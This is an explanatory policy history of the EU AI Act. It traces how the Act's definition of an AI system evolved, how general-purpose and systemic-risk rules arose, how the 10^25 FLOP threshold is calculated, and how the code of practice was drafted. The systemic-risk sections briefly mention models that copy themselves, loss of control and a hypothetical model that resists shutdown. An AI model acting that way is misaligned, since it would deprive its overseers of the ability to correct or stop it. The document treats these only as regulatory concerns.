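Member states had the same worry about ordinary software, and Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act institutions debate definition of AI* (2023), a law firm's comparison of the versions, presents it as their main concern. Eighteen of them sent written comments to Slovenia, which chaired the Council's talks in the second half of 2021. Slovenia's compromise text, published as the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), kept the annex but introduced the verb "infers", requiring a system to infer how to achieve its objectives "using learning, reasoning or modelling".

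Trincado Castán found no explanation of the word in the Council's later papers, but Slovenia had given one in the note to its compromise. Slovenia wanted the definition to require that an AI system be capable of determining how to reach an objective, partly so that the Act would not cover traditional software. Slovenia also replaced "software" with "system". That October, a commenter had warned the Council that "software" might not cover AI built entirely in hardware.

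The Council adopted its negotiating position on 6 December 2022, after further work under the French and Czech presidencies. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) dropped the annex and moved two of its three groups of techniques into the definition. To count as AI, a system had to operate "with elements of autonomy" and infer how to achieve its objectives "using machine learning and/or logic- and knowledge based approaches". The Commission could still specify and update the techniques in those groups, but only by implementing acts, which it adopts under the supervision of national governments.

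The Council added in a recital that a system using "rules defined solely by natural persons" to carry out operations automatically was not AI. Recitals are explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law that help courts interpret it but are not themselves binding. BusinessEurope (2022), the main European employers' federation, commended the Council's work on the definition but remained "gravely troubled" by the Act's overall direction.

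The change was smaller than it looked because, as Trincado Castán points out, most of the deleted statistical group reappeared in the recitals as examples of the two remaining groups. The Council named logistic regression there as a machine-learning technique. Statistical methods therefore still counted when a system used them to learn, but using them no longer made a program AI by itself. This version classified the three programs more clearly than any other the EU produced, covering the credit-scoring program and the chatbot but not the tax calculator.

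The definition was clear, but it tied the law to particular techniques again. The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha and colleagues had already objected in 2021 that programs built in other ways can pose similar risks to people's rights. The European AI Forum, an industry group, had suggested extending the law to any software with effects equivalent to those of AI. This would have closed the gap, but companies would have had to guess which effects were equivalent.

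### Parliament turns to the OECD

Axel Voss, a German conservative, wanted Parliament to narrow the definition further than the Council had. In March 2022, his draft opinion for Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee limited it to machine learning and certain optimisation methods. He argued that only systems that learn are unpredictable and opaque enough to need special rules. The Governance in AI Research Group, an academic group, had argued the opposite in the Commission's consultation, saying that a knowledge-based system can be dangerous precisely because its explanations are good, since a plausible explanation may persuade a user to follow bad advice.

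In March 2023, Parliament's political groups agreed on a definition of an AI system close to the OECD's. Biometric Update's *EU AI Act definition of AI aligns with OECD definition* reports that conservatives had favoured a narrower definition and left-of-centre groups a broader one. The OECD's wording was a convenient compromise because neither side had written it. According to Agence Europe's *AI Act MEPs fine tune their position ahead of a vote*, several political groups and industry bodies had asked for alignment with the OECD.

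Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023. Its definition covered any machine-based system that works with "varying levels of autonomy" and generates outputs for "explicit or implicit objectives". The definition named no techniques. Parliament justified it on grounds of legal certainty, harmonisation with other countries and wide acceptance.

This version is more durable than a list but much less precise. Parliament wrote in a recital that learning, reasoning and modelling distinguish AI from simpler software, but put none of them in the definition. Fernandez Llorca and colleagues criticise the definition for failing to separate AI from other software, and Trincado Castán also doubts that it does. The tax calculator, for example, runs on a machine and produces a result without further help once the user has typed in an income, and it is debatable whether that amounts to autonomy.

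The phrase "implicit objectives" also drew criticism from the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who objected that it invites science-fiction scenarios in which machines have goals of their own. The Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research centre at Berkeley, had explained the idea with a more ordinary example, a self-driving car whose explicit objective is to get from one place to another and whose implicit objectives include not hitting pedestrians. Parliament also removed "content" from the list of outputs, but stated in a recital that content counts as a prediction, so its text still covered chatbots.

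On 8 November 2023, during the EU's final negotiations, the OECD revised its definition to say that an AI system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". Trincado Castán shows that much of the new language had first appeared in EU drafts. The verb "infers" was in the Council's text, "explicit or implicit objectives" in Parliament's, and "content" in the Commission's. IAPP's *OECD updates its definition of artificial intelligence* (2023) reported that the new wording would form the basis of the definition in the AI Act.

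The EU negotiators reached a deal a month later and adopted the OECD's wording almost unchanged. The EU and the OECD had each drawn on the other's drafting, so it is difficult to credit the final words to one body. Many EU governments belong to the OECD, and the Commission takes part in its work, so the same officials could press for a phrase in both places.

### The final definition, element by element

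The definition in Article 3(1) has applied since 2 February 2025. The European Commission approved a first version of its guidelines on the definition four days later. The final version, the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), followed on 29 July. It divides the definition into seven elements:

1. An AI system is "machine-based". This includes quantum computers and even biological systems, if they can compute.
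2. It works "with varying levels of autonomy". A program that depends on a person for its inputs still qualifies if it generates the output by itself.
3. It "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", meaning that it may go on learning while in use. Because of the word "may", a system that never changes can still be AI.
4. It has "explicit or implicit objectives". A developer may code these directly, or an observer may deduce them from how the system behaves.
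5. It "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs".
6. Its outputs include predictions, content, recommendations and decisions.
7. Those outputs "can influence physical or virtual environments", so changing data on a computer is enough.

An AI system's objectives differ from its intended purpose, which is the use its provider has in mind. A corporate chatbot's objective may be to answer questions accurately, while its intended purpose is to help one department with its work. The intended purpose usually determines whether a system is high-risk.

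Six of the definition's seven elements exclude very little. The tax calculator runs on a machine, works by itself once it has an input and has a clear objective, and the definition does not require it to adapt. The amount it displays could count as a decision and influence what someone pays. Whether the calculator is an AI system therefore depends almost entirely on whether it infers.

### What "infers" means

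Recital 12 of the Act gives the verb "infer" two senses. The first is the process of obtaining outputs from inputs while the system is in use, which excludes almost nothing because every program turns inputs into outputs. The second is a capability to derive models or algorithms from inputs or data, which mainly concerns how the system was built. The Commission reads the phrase "infers how to generate outputs" as referring to this building phase. Applying the phrase therefore means asking where the program's method of producing outputs came from.

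A chatbot infers its method from its training text. A credit score whose weights come from the records of past borrowers also infers, on an ordinary reading. A tax calculator follows a method written by its programmer, so it falls under the exclusion in recital 12, which repeats the Council's wish to leave out systems that rely only on rules written by people.

Expert systems complicate this distinction. In the 1970s, researchers encoded doctors' knowledge as rules in MYCIN, a program that diagnosed blood infections. The Commission treats such programs as AI, even though people wrote all the rules, because a component called an inference engine combines them to reach conclusions about new cases. A tax program that selected which of several hundred rules to combine could be an AI system, while a calculator that applied the same rules in a fixed order would not be. The boundary therefore depends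 on how the software uses its rules, and a customer or judge cannot tell that from the result.

It is also unclear whether recital 12 gives a complete list of techniques. It says that the techniques that allow inference "include" machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches. Trincado Castán reads these as examples, since the legislature had deliberately stopped defining AI by technique. The Commission calls them "AI techniques" and organises its explanation around them. If only these techniques count, the recital preserves the Council's narrower approach.

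### The guidelines and the credit score

The Act requires the Commission to publish guidelines on the definition, and it consulted stakeholders and a board of national representatives before doing so. They are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission also warns that no exhaustive list of AI and non-AI systems is possible. It nevertheless describes four kinds of software that fall outside the definition:

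- Basic data processing follows fixed instructions. Examples are sorting a customer database, using an ordinary spreadsheet and displaying sales figures on a dashboard.
- Classical heuristics are hand-made shortcuts for finding a good enough answer. The Commission's example is a chess program that looks ahead through possible moves and scores each position by a preset formula.
- Simple prediction systems perform no better than a basic statistical rule, such as predicting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average.
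- Systems for improving mathematical optimisation speed up established calculations. A weather service might use machine learning to approximate the behaviour of clouds within a physical simulation, for instance.

The tax calculator fits the description of basic data processing. The exclusions for simple prediction and optimisation are harder to justify from the text of the Act. The Commission concedes that some of these systems can infer, but excludes them because they have limited capacity to analyse patterns and adjust their output, although Article 3(1) sets no minimum capacity. The chess example is also hard to justify, because the Commission elsewhere counts "search and optimisation methods" among the logic-based techniques that make a system AI.

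The greatest difficulty for the credit score is a sentence about optimisation, in which the Commission excludes systems that improve mathematical optimisation, or that speed up and approximate established methods "such as linear or logistic regression". The Commission explains that these models can infer but do not go beyond "basic data processing", and that many years of established use may be a sign of this. A bank could conclude that its logistic-regression score is not AI, because the method is very well established and the explanation seems to describe the regression models themselves.

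The arguments are better for a narrower reading, in which the exclusion covers only tools that speed up technical calculations. The Commission's examples are weather simulations and satellite bandwidth, not judgments about people. It describes supervised learning as learning from labelled examples, and the credit score is built that way, from records of borrowers who did or did not repay. The legislature also put credit scoring on the high-risk list, which would achieve much less if the exclusion covered one of the industry's standard methods. How long a method has been used also has little bearing on whether it treats applicants fairly.

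Trincado Castán's own attempt to draw the line, published before the guidelines, has a similar problem. It would exclude the statistics package SPSS because SPSS only processes data according to programmed rules. But an analyst can use SPSS to fit a logistic regression to past loans and give the resulting formula to a bank, so a package that is not an AI system may be used to make one.

The table shows how each version treats the three programs.

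| Program | Commission, 2021 | Council, 2022 | Final Article 3(1) | 2025 guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written tax calculator | Disputed: the Commission meant to exclude it, but critics thought the list covered almost all software | Not covered | Not covered, unless it reasons over its rules like an expert system | Not covered |
| Logistic-regression credit score | Covered | Covered: a recital names the method | Covered on an ordinary reading | Disputed: depends on how one reads the optimisation exclusion |
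| Chatbot | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |

In *EU – Guidance on "AI systems"*, the law firm Linklaters calls the definition opaque and says the guidelines "muddy the waters further", but suggests that the grey area may matter little in practice. This is probably right for most software, since the Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no duties under the Act. The uncertainty matters much more for simple statistical models in high-risk uses such as lending. A company can save a lot of money by deciding that such a model is not AI, and an authority that disagreed would have to defend its view against the Commission's wording.

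### Defining the risk instead

Some scholars think that trying to define AI was a mistake. Schuett proposes that legislatures instead name the sources of the risks they want to reduce. A source could be a technique such as reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and error), an application such as facial recognition, or a capability such as the ability to act on the physical world. Smuha and colleagues suggested that the EU might call its law a "Software Act", and AlgorithmWatch wanted it to cover all automated decision-making.

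The case for defining uses is strongest in examples like lending. An applicant whom a bank wrongly refuses suffers the same loss whether the bank used a neural network, a logistic regression or a spreadsheet. A law on automated credit decisions would cover all three, whether or not the program infers. The AI Act partly takes this approach, because its high-risk list consists mostly of uses. But its definition of an AI system excludes some programs put to those uses, for reasons that have little to do with the danger. Trincado Castán accepts that the definition does not follow the Act's risks, but sees this as an advantage because other EU laws with different aims can share it.

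The main disadvantage of covering all software in a listed field is that the AI Act's heavy duties would fall on many small firms whose products nobody had thought dangerous. Supporters of the broader approach point to Canada's directive on automated decision-making and to the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in 2022. Trincado Castán replies that these are poor models for the EU because the Canadian rules bind only federal government bodies and the American bill applied only to large companies. Another disadvantage is that if each law defined its own target, a program might count as AI under one EU law but not under another.

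Defining AI by its properties instead of its uses still relies on vague words. "Opaque" and "unpredictable" are no easier to apply than "infers", and whether they describe a model may depend on who is judging it. A data scientist may understand a model that a loan officer does not. Capabilities are more concrete, but officials need reliable tests for them and must update those tests as the technology changes.

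A list of uses also works badly for chatbots, because the same chatbot can draft a letter, explain a medical result or rank job applicants, and its developer may not know which of these a customer intends. The EU dealt with this partly by regulating general-purpose AI models separately from AI systems, which gave it another term to define. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) notes that "model" originally meant a representation of something in the world, and that today's large language models are not obviously models in that sense.

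## How catastrophic risk entered the EU AI Act

When the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it included no rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. The proposal regulated AI by intended purpose, and such a model may have none when its developer releases it. *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act* (Boine and Rolnick, 2023) compared the problem to fitting a square peg into a round hole. A small company that built a hiring tool on someone else's model would have had to meet the duties for high-risk systems itself and negotiate with the developer for the information it needed.

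The final Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose models, with the heaviest duties for those that pose "systemic risk". Some campaigners had argued for such rules because of bias and other harms from existing models and the burden on small firms. Others feared that future models could escape human control and cause human extinction. Both concerns made it into the text, but in different places and by different routes.

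### The first texts on general-purpose AI

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit organisation concerned with extreme risks from technology, took part early. Its *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* (2021) argued that future systems would be more general than GPT-3, then OpenAI's best-known language model, and that the EU should assess all their intended uses and foreseeable misuses. That August, Clarke, Whittlestone and colleagues (2021), researchers at a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk, welcomed the planned law in their *Submission of Feedback to the European Commission’s Proposal for a Regulation*.

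Three months later, the Council of the EU's first text on general-purpose AI, Slovenia's *Presidency compromise text* (2021), proposed an exemption. Under its new Article 52a, selling a general-purpose AI system would not trigger any of the Act's requirements. The institute may have helped to put the subject on the agenda, but the only evidence for this is the timing, and the institute did not want an exemption.

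In May 2022 the Future of Life Institute made a fuller case in *General Purpose AI and the AI Act*, which did not mention extinction. The paper argued that a single flaw in a general-purpose system could affect hundreds of products built on it. Researchers had found anti-Muslim bias in GPT-3, for example. The institute took its economic argument from ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that promotes responsible AI: if the Act exempted developers, small European companies would have to make mostly American systems comply with the law, which might be impossible.

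On 13 May 2022 France, which then chaired the Council's talks, proposed deleting the exemption so that the Act would cover general-purpose systems that customers might use for high-risk purposes. Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022) reproduces the official reason given in the recital, which was to ensure "a fair sharing of responsibilities" among the companies involved.

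The institute's own influence is harder to establish. France gave its new articles the same numbers the institute had used in its proposals, 4a to 4c, but the institute mentioned in its paper that France was already considering a move to Article 4a. The institute also borrowed from legislators. Its definition of a general-purpose system closely follows Slovenia's recital, which Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) quotes.

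Shrishak and Uuk (2022) similarly warned in *The EU AI law will not be future-proof* that the original exclusion endangered fundamental rights and safety. Shrishak worked for a civil liberties group and Uuk for the Future of Life Institute. The Mozilla Foundation's *How the EU can take on general purpose AI* also pointed to bias against women and people of colour.

In its position of 6 December 2022, the Council wanted providers of general-purpose systems to have duties similar to those for high-risk systems, once the Commission had adapted those duties through implementing acts. A provider could avoid the duties by excluding all high-risk uses in good faith. OpenAI had released ChatGPT only six days before the Council took this position, so the release cannot be why the Council decided to regulate these systems.

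### ChatGPT and the pause letter

ChatGPT had more effect on Parliament, which was still working on its position. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) reports that ChatGPT's popularity took EU legislators by surprise. The chatbot had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Elon Musk and more than 1,000 other technology figures supported it. The letter warned that machines could "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace" people, the Jerusalem Post reported. The institute had based its arguments in Brussels on bias and costs a year earlier, but it was now campaigning publicly about loss of control.

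Twelve members of the European Parliament working on the Act replied in April with *A call to action on very powerful AI from the European Parliament* (2023). They included Brando Benifei and Dragoş Tudorache, who jointly led Parliament's work. The twelve disagreed with some of the letter's "more alarmist statements" but accepted its "core message" that powerful AI needed political attention. They called for an international summit and promised rules for foundation models, which developers train on broad data so that others can adapt them to many tasks. Tudorache separately described the call for a pause as "unnecessarily alarmist", according to Fox News' *EU seeks AI regulation, calls summit on emerging tech*.

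This reply is the best evidence of the pause letter's effect. The twelve legislators wrote that rapid advances and wide public access to powerful AI had made them reconsider their work, and mentioned the letter only after that. ChatGPT and similar products therefore seem to have been the main reason they reconsidered. The letter gave them an occasion to make a public promise, but they did not take up its call for a pause.

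Some critics of the pause letter wanted similar rules for other reasons. That April, Kak and Myers West (2023) and other AI experts urged the EU not to exempt general-purpose AI in *General Purpose AI Poses Serious Risks*, which more than 50 people and organisations supported. One of those experts, Timnit Gebru, had criticised the letter for dwelling on hypothetical dangers instead of present harms. Both camps wanted Parliament to regulate these models, so we cannot tell from its decision to do so which one persuaded it.

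Parliament's committees approved the promised rules on 11 May 2023, and the full Parliament adopted them on 14 June. Article 28b of the adopted text would have required developers of foundation models to reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. It would also have required them to check their training data, limit energy use, and document and register their models.

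The article also required an appropriate level of "corrigibility", a word AI safety researchers use for a system's property of letting people correct it or shut it down. This is the clearest sign that the debate about loss of control may have influenced the article, although legislators may have meant only that developers should be able to fix errors. The word does not appear in the final duties.

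### The extinction statement

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and company leaders signed it. The statement cannot have led to Article 28b, because Parliament's committees had approved the article nineteen days earlier.

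Warnings of this kind did change how campaigners presented their case. In July, *FLI Position Paper* (Brakel and Uuk, 2023) began with warnings from eminent researchers about the safety of advanced AI, though it also mentioned "ongoing and growing harms". Brakel and Uuk's institute had not relied on such warnings in its 2022 paper.

Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, quoted the extinction statement in her State of the Union speech that September. ANSA (2023), the Italian news agency, reported that she then proposed a global panel of scientists, companies and independent experts, modelled on the UN's climate panel. Mangin reports in *Ursula von der Leyen announces forthcoming initiative* that she also urged legislators to adopt the AI Act as soon as possible. She used the statement to argue for the panel, however, and its only connection to the systemic-risk rules, which the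 Commission later helped to draft, is that it came before them.

### Three governments object

That autumn, negotiators began to consider stricter rules for the most powerful models. Spain, which now chaired the Council's talks, circulated ideas on 17 October in the Council of the EU's *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023). These included a new AI Office to enforce the rules and a register of approved outside experts who would red-team models by trying to make them misbehave.

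A month later, France, Germany and Italy objected in *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). They argued that the risks lay in how people applied AI, not in the technology, and opposed imposing "un-tested norms" on foundation models. They rejected a two-tier system and instead proposed "mandatory self-regulation", in which every developer would publish a model card describing a model's abilities, limits and test results. Developers would face no penalties at first.

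Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023), a law firm's commentary, attributes this position to pressure from the countries' own AI companies. France's Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha both developed foundation models. Brussels Signal's *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on AI rules* (2023) instead reports that the governments feared customers might trust smaller European developers less if only large, mostly American ones had binding duties. Both sides were therefore concerned about small firms, but the Future of Life Institute had wanted to protect those that build products on general-purpose AI, while the three governments wanted to protect those that develop it.

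The trade association DIGITALEUROPE (2023) warned that a firm with 50 employees could pay well over €300,000 to put a single AI product on the market. This figure is similar to the earlier estimates for a firm that sells a high-risk system and has no quality management system, so it is poor evidence of compliance costs for foundation models. In *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results*, the German law professor Hacker (2023) cited a study that put compliance at roughly 1% of the total development cost of a fairly advanced model. He thought every serious developer could afford this.

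### The December deal

The dispute nearly stopped the Act, and Parliament's officials walked out of a meeting. The Commission then proposed a compromise that kept two tiers but weakened the duties. On 28 November Spain circulated a full draft, the Council of the EU's *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023), which let companies show compliance by following codes of practice. A footnote called for a recital on model cards, which the three governments had requested ten days earlier. The governments had lost on the two tiers, but their paper probably influenced how the draft handled documentation.

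Negotiators changed the draft considerably before the Act became law.

| | Spanish draft, 28 November 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute that creates a presumption | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^25 operations |
| At least 10,000 business users in the EU | A separate threshold | One of the criteria in Annex XIII |
| Duty to evaluate the model | All general-purpose models | Only models with systemic risk |
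| Fundamental rights in the definition of systemic risk | No | Yes |
| Human control over AI | Not mentioned, though the recitals were unfinished | Mentioned in recital 110 |

Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023) reported on 7 December that the compute threshold had fallen to 10^25. The draft's higher threshold matched the one for reporting duties in President Biden's executive order on AI that October. No model on the market was known to have used that much compute, so the draft threshold would probably have covered no models at first, which may be why negotiators lowered it. Hacker estimated that the new threshold covered GPT-4, possibly Google's Gemini, and perhaps one or two others.

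The negotiators reached a political agreement on 8 December after a 36-hour session. Parliament approved the Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions.

### What counts as a systemic risk

Under Article 3(65), a systemic risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, because the models reach many users or because they have actual or foreseeable negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread widely through products built on the models.

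The definition does not mention extinction or loss of control. Recital 110 gives examples, including help with making biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, models that copy themselves, discrimination and disinformation. It also mentions "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" (alignment means that an AI system pursues what people want it to). The largest disaster it lists is far short of extinction: a chain reaction that could affect "an entire city", a whole field of activity or a whole community.

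The Act's phrase on control had already appeared in the Bletchley Declaration, which the EU and 28 countries signed on 1 November 2023 at a summit on AI safety in Britain. The examples of self-replicating models and a city-wide chain reaction appear in a code of conduct that the G7 countries published two days earlier. Concern about loss of control therefore entered the Act at least partly through international agreements. In April, the twelve MEPs had called for a summit, and Britain announced one eight days after the extinction statement, but timing alone does not show that either the call or the statement led to it.

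The arguments about rights had a stronger legal result, since fundamental rights are part of the binding definition, while control over AI appears only in a non-binding recital. In March 2025, several of the Act's negotiators protested when a draft code of practice made it voluntary to assess risks to rights and democracy. They wrote to the responsible Commission vice-president that "this was never the intention of the trilogue agreement" (*Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*, 2025).

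Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the Act writes uncertainty about these models into law instead of resolving it, because "systemic risk" is such a broad and flexible category. An election campaign full of AI-generated lies and a model that resists being shut down could both qualify, although a developer would need very different tests to detect them.

### How a model comes under the strict rules

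A general-purpose model has systemic risk under Article 51 if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of computer arithmetic, to train it. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, but may argue that, exceptionally, the model presents no systemic risk.

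Legal scholars disagree about how much a developer has to disprove to avoid the strict rules. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that high-impact capabilities are necessary but not sufficient for those rules to apply, and that the model must also pose a systemic risk as Article 3(65) defines it. On this reading, a developer could admit that its model is among the most advanced and still avoid the rules by showing that it poses no such risk.

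For models below the threshold, the Commission uses the criteria in Annex XIII. It considers:

- the number of parameters, which are the adjustable numbers inside a model
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute, or signs of it such as cost and energy use
- the types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
- test results, including how autonomously the model can act and which tools it can use
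- the model's reach among businesses, which the Act presumes to be high if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access
- the number of registered end users

Spain's draft listed only the number of parameters or the training data, the cost of training, and test results. The annex now also lists autonomy and tool use, which makes it easier for the Commission to consider loss of control. But the Commission can also use the annex to designate a model mainly because so many people depend on it.

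All providers of general-purpose models must meet documentation and copyright requirements, with some exceptions for open-source models. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate those models, including by red-teaming, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. They must report serious incidents and protect the model and the equipment it runs on from cyberattack. *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024), a guide for software developers, also lists prompt notification of the Commission as an extra duty. A code of practice gives the details, and a scientific panel can alert the Commission to dangerous models.

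These duties fit the weak version of the precautionary principle, because a developer must test its model but needs no licence to release it. Many of them also require gathering evidence.

### Working out the threshold

Developers can estimate training compute with a simple formula:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token in its training data, a language model uses about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (one multiplication and one addition) and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

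A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

This is about 63% of the threshold, so the presumption does not apply. A model with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens needs

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP,

which is nearly four times the threshold. These are roughly the sizes of two models that Meta released in 2024. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) named the larger one, Llama 3.1 405B, among the models that the strict rules probably covered, along with versions of OpenAI's GPT-4, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude.

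The smaller model could also cross the threshold of 10^25 FLOP with the same number of parameters if its developer trained it on about 24 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion. The formula is only an approximation, and for models that use part of their network for each token, only the parameters in use count. A developer close to the threshold would need to keep proper records of the compute it uses.

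### Compute as a measure of danger

The main argument for using compute is that a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training begins, but can test a model's abilities only once the model exists. More compute has also generally produced more capable models. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) describes the threshold as the Act's most concrete way to identify models with systemic risk. The threshold is best understood as a filter that selects models for closer examination.

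But the compute threshold can miss dangerous models. Better training methods and data let developers get the same ability from less compute. Microsoft's Phi-3, with 3.8 billion parameters, outperformed some much larger models on a widely used test of knowledge. Developers can also make a finished model more capable by connecting it to tools or letting it work longer on each problem. The European Commission accepts that a model below the threshold may pose systemic risks because of its reach or its scaffolding, the software that helps it carry out tasks.

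Hacker thought in 2023 that the threshold was too high. He wanted the Commission to lower it to 10^24, which would have covered GPT-3.5 and the early versions of Claude and Google's Bard. He believed such models already created safety and cybersecurity risks. The lower threshold would catch more dangerous models, but also many harmless ones, including the 70-billion-parameter model above if it had no worrying abilities.

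Specialised models are particularly hard to classify. ESM3, a protein model, used about 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate it anyway, partly because the criteria in Annex XIII include the type of input and output. The Commission would first have to accept that a protein model performs a wide enough range of tasks to be general-purpose, which is open to dispute.

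### The threshold in 2026

The legislature expected the threshold to be revised. The Commission has an explicit mandate to change it and to add benchmarks and other indicators of capability, as *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains. Yet *The Case for ESM3* still treated 10^25 as the threshold in force in May 2026.

Far more models exceed the Act's compute threshold now than when negotiators chose it. In July 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds* found only one model available in the EU whose developer had officially reported exceeding it, Inflection-2, and a handful of others that probably had. By mid-2025, the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 worldwide. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models of the time, but the threshold stays the same until the Commission changes it. A model just above the threshold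 in 2026 is well behind the leading ones, so its developer has a better argument that it should not be presumed to have high-impact capabilities. Raising the threshold would spare such developers from having to make that argument, but it would also exempt models that may be more capable than GPT-4 was in 2023, when negotiators wanted the rules to cover it.

The Digital Omnibus on AI postponed the high-risk duties but not the duties for general-purpose models, which have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission has been able to fine providers of these models since 2 August 2026. An April 2026 list of unresolved issues included the division of powers between the AI Office and national authorities over AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model (Council of the EU, 2026). As of October 2026, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service, the Commission had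 not yet requested official technical standards for general-purpose models.

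## The EU code of practice and scientific panel for advanced models

The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to test them and reduce the risks, but gives almost no detail about which tests to run, how much risk is acceptable or who should check the results. Legislators expected official technical standards to fill these gaps eventually. Until then, developers can show compliance by following a code of practice, which Article 56 required the Commission's AI Office to organise. Independent experts wrote the Code after legislators had passed the Act. Another group of experts, the Scientific Panel, now advises the AI Office on enforcement.

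### Four working groups and a thousand participants

The AI Office held a consultation in the summer of 2024 that drew almost 430 responses. It opened the drafting on 30 September with an online meeting of nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities, campaign groups and public bodies. The four working groups covered transparency and copyright, the assessment of systemic risks, technical safeguards, and the way companies manage risk internally.

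Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs wrote the code. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who had signed the extinction statement, chaired the group on technical safeguards, and Marietje Schaake, a former Dutch member of the European Parliament, chaired the one on internal management. Participants could comment on each draft but did not vote, so the chairs decided which objections to accept. They published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. They missed the Act's deadline of 2 May and released the final version on 10 July 2025, about three weeks before the duties for general-purpose models began to apply.

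The Code has chapters on transparency and copyright for all providers of general-purpose models, and a much longer one on safety and security for those whose models pose systemic risk. The chairs did not say how much systemic risk is acceptable, so a company that signs must set its own criteria, based on measurable levels of risk such as a model's capabilities, and justify them to the AI Office. In the feed-additive cases, the EU's court had treated deciding how much risk is acceptable as a task for political institutions, but for advanced models the developer decides first and officials review the decision.

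The Code has needed further interpretation. For example, it requires signatories to allocate four kinds of responsibility for risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. In October 2026 the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a legal analysis of this commitment with a detailed checklist for companies.

Signatories must also have independent outsiders evaluate their models, unless a model is about as safe as one already assessed or they cannot find a suitable evaluator. The AI Office proposed a scoring system for deciding who is suitable and discussed it with 19 organisations in July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. It chose organisations with experience of evaluating models, some of which it might later score.

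### The list of systemic risks

The drafting changed which risks a company must always assess. The clearest example is discrimination.

| Version | Risks that signatories had to assess | Treatment of discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; automated AI research; manipulation; large-scale discrimination | Required |
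| Third draft, March 2025 | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; harmful manipulation | Optional |
| Final Code, July 2025 | The same four, plus any other systemic risks the company identifies | The company must consider it when looking for other risks |

The chairs kept discrimination on the required list in December, then moved it to an optional list in March, along with other threats to rights and democracy. Several of the Act's negotiators protested this change in their letter to the Commission. The Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights group, also objected.

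Companies had been asking for a less demanding Code, and in February 2025 Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, called its requirements unworkable. But the chairs did not attribute changes in the drafts to particular commenters, so the timing is only weak evidence that companies got discrimination removed from the list of risks. A legal argument also supported the shorter list. The Act confines systemic risks to those specific to the most advanced models, and much simpler software can discriminate against job applicants. Critics could answer that the Act's definition also names fundamental rights.

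In the final version, the chairs restored part of what they had removed. A signatory must follow a set procedure to look for systemic risks beyond the four, including risks to fundamental rights, but it decides for itself whether any of these qualify as systemic. It must assess loss of control even if it considers the danger fanciful, but it may conclude after a review that discrimination by its model is not a systemic risk. This reverses the Act's priorities, which give fundamental rights more legal weight than control over AI. The chairs also merged automated AI research into the loss of control category.

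The Commission still counts threats to fundamental rights as systemic risks. When enforcement began, it listed them alongside the Code's four risks, according to the Associated Press report *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (McNeil, 2026).

### Complaints about industry access

Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl argued in April 2025 that large technology companies had privileged access to the drafting of the code. Model providers attended separate workshops with the chairs. Most other participants had to make their case in large online meetings, where they could submit written questions and vote for the ones they wanted answered.

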